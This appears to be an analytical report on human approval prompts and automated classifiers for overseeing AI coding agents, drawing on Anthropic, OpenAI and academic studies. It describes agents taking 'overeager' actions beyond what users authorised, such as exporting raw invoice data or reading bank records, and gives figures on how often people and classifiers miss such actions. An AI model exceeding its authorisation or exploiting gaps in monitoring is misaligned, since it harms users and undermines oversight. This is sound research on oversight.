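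The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, which would leave fewer commands to refuse.

Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything. But a plan can differ from what the user wants in many harmless ways, so even a careful user would reject far more plans than commands. The gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands therefore reflects both a difference in attention and a difference in how often rejection is the right answer.

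The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence than approval rates that prompts are a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff. Like the anaesthetists who silenced their monitors, these users no longer get the alert, so approval rates leave them out.

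Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Digital Watch Observatory, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in, which may be a better use of their attention.

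### One dangerous command among routine ones

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment saw one prompt that deserved refusal, so it tests attention more directly than an approval rate does. The company also ran its automated classifier, a program that reviews actions in place of the user, on the same 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and the testers refused 143 (13.6%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements give the full breakdown:

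| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Testers backing up the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that the classifier would still let 11% of the harmful commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks.

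The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on it. In a separate test, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocks harmless actions.

Fatigue during the session can explain few of the misses. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so about 83 of every 95 late misses would have happened even at the early refusal rate. Still, the refusal rate fell by about 70%.

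To test whether the early misses came from habit or from failure to see the danger, an experimenter could put the dangerous command in the first prompt and ask everyone who approved it what the command would do. Those who could explain it knew enough to see the danger, and probably either had not read the prompt or had not cared.

Anthropic did not vary the share of needless prompts. Testers who had answered 50 prompts were more tired than those who had answered five, but they also had more evidence that prompts were harmless, so the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect overload, learned distrust or both. Separating these effects would require two groups to answer the same number of prompts with different shares of dangerous ones. Anthropic also did not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who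 clicked fastest.

### When the prompt hides the danger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence about people's failure to see the danger. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the request itself did not reveal. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

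Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
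| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Fatigue is unlikely to explain these errors, because each person made only 12 decisions. Learned distrust is also unlikely, because half of the requests deserved refusal. If a refusal counts as a response to danger, the reviewers' sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the fullest display. This suggests that the extra information helped people tell dangerous requests from safe ones, and didn't only make them warier. It is unclear whether rearranging the facts helped beyond supplying them, because the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

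The volunteers with the short description refused 45% of the unsafe requests, many of which were well disguised. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of blatantly dangerous commands, even when fresh. The people and tasks were different, but one plausible reason for the gap is that the volunteers had no other work to do and every second request they saw was unsafe.

More detailed prompts take longer to read. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed a person's approval. At 33 seconds each, reading those prompts would take more than six and a half hours, so detailed prompts are practical only if most of the other prompts are eliminated.

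### What developers say they do

Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Since people tend to overstate their diligence, respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest.

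About 77% also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In effect, they turn a binary alert into a graded one by using the type of action as a rough guide to risk. This works for an explicit delete command, but not for a routine-looking script that deletes files when it runs.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents and 43% among the rest. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained just by heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more carelessly. Developers who carefully reviewed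 most of the agent's code did not approve actions significantly more carefully than others. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the agent's changes line by line, were more careful with four of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and the survey can't show what caused what.

### A filter in two stages

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky types of action and the user normally sees no prompt. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

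The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to flag an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same evidence step by step and decides whether to block it. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the miss rate on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The lower three rows of the table apply those rates to an assumed 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

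| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Flags per 100,000 actions | about 8,600 | about 480 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 93 | 83 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 94% of the flags and misses ten more dangerous actions. This is partly the ordinary trade-off from a stricter threshold, but reasoning also improves the judgement. The first stage has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9, and the two stages together have a sensitivity of about 3.6. If Anthropic had only tightened the first stage until it flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, that stage would have missed about 41% of the overeager ones, compared with 17% for the two stages together.

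These figures are rough because the sample has only 52 cases. A 17% miss rate is about nine missed actions, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

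Auto mode also shifts most false alarms from the user to the agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to approve actions again only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. A needless block therefore usually makes the agent retry without interrupting the user. A lower alert threshold is justified when false alarms do less harm, so a system can be more cautious when its alerts go to a machine than when they go to a person.

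OpenAI's system has a similar effect. In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, the automated reviewer refused seven of 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three, so the user would see three prompts instead of 720. In a test on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI was also testing its own product and did not compare the reviewer with people.

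The evidence from everyday use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode were no safer.

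### Do people read the remaining prompts more carefully?

If needless prompts make people careless, removing them should improve people's answers to the remaining prompts. The simulated reviewer who tires with each request does improve in this way, but only because its designer assumed it would. Yan's (2026) experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* allows a small test with real people, although Yan designed it for another purpose.

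The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group of 34 approved or denied all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a model automatically approved eight safe actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request, for participants to decide. This filter raised the share of prompts that should have been denied from 39% to 70%.

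People with the filter did not respond any better. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, while those who saw every action blocked 59.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have liked the extra help, since more than 80% in both groups approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

A third group of 35 wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw and blocked only about 40% overall. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable.

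Each session had 18 actions and lasted about 11 minutes, so overload and distrust had little time to build up. Even the unfiltered prompts were far more credible than the ones developers usually see. The experiment still suggests that a filter alone won't help people who don't recognize what is wrong with a request. It can't show how someone would answer a prompt after weeks in which the automated reviewer has handled everything.
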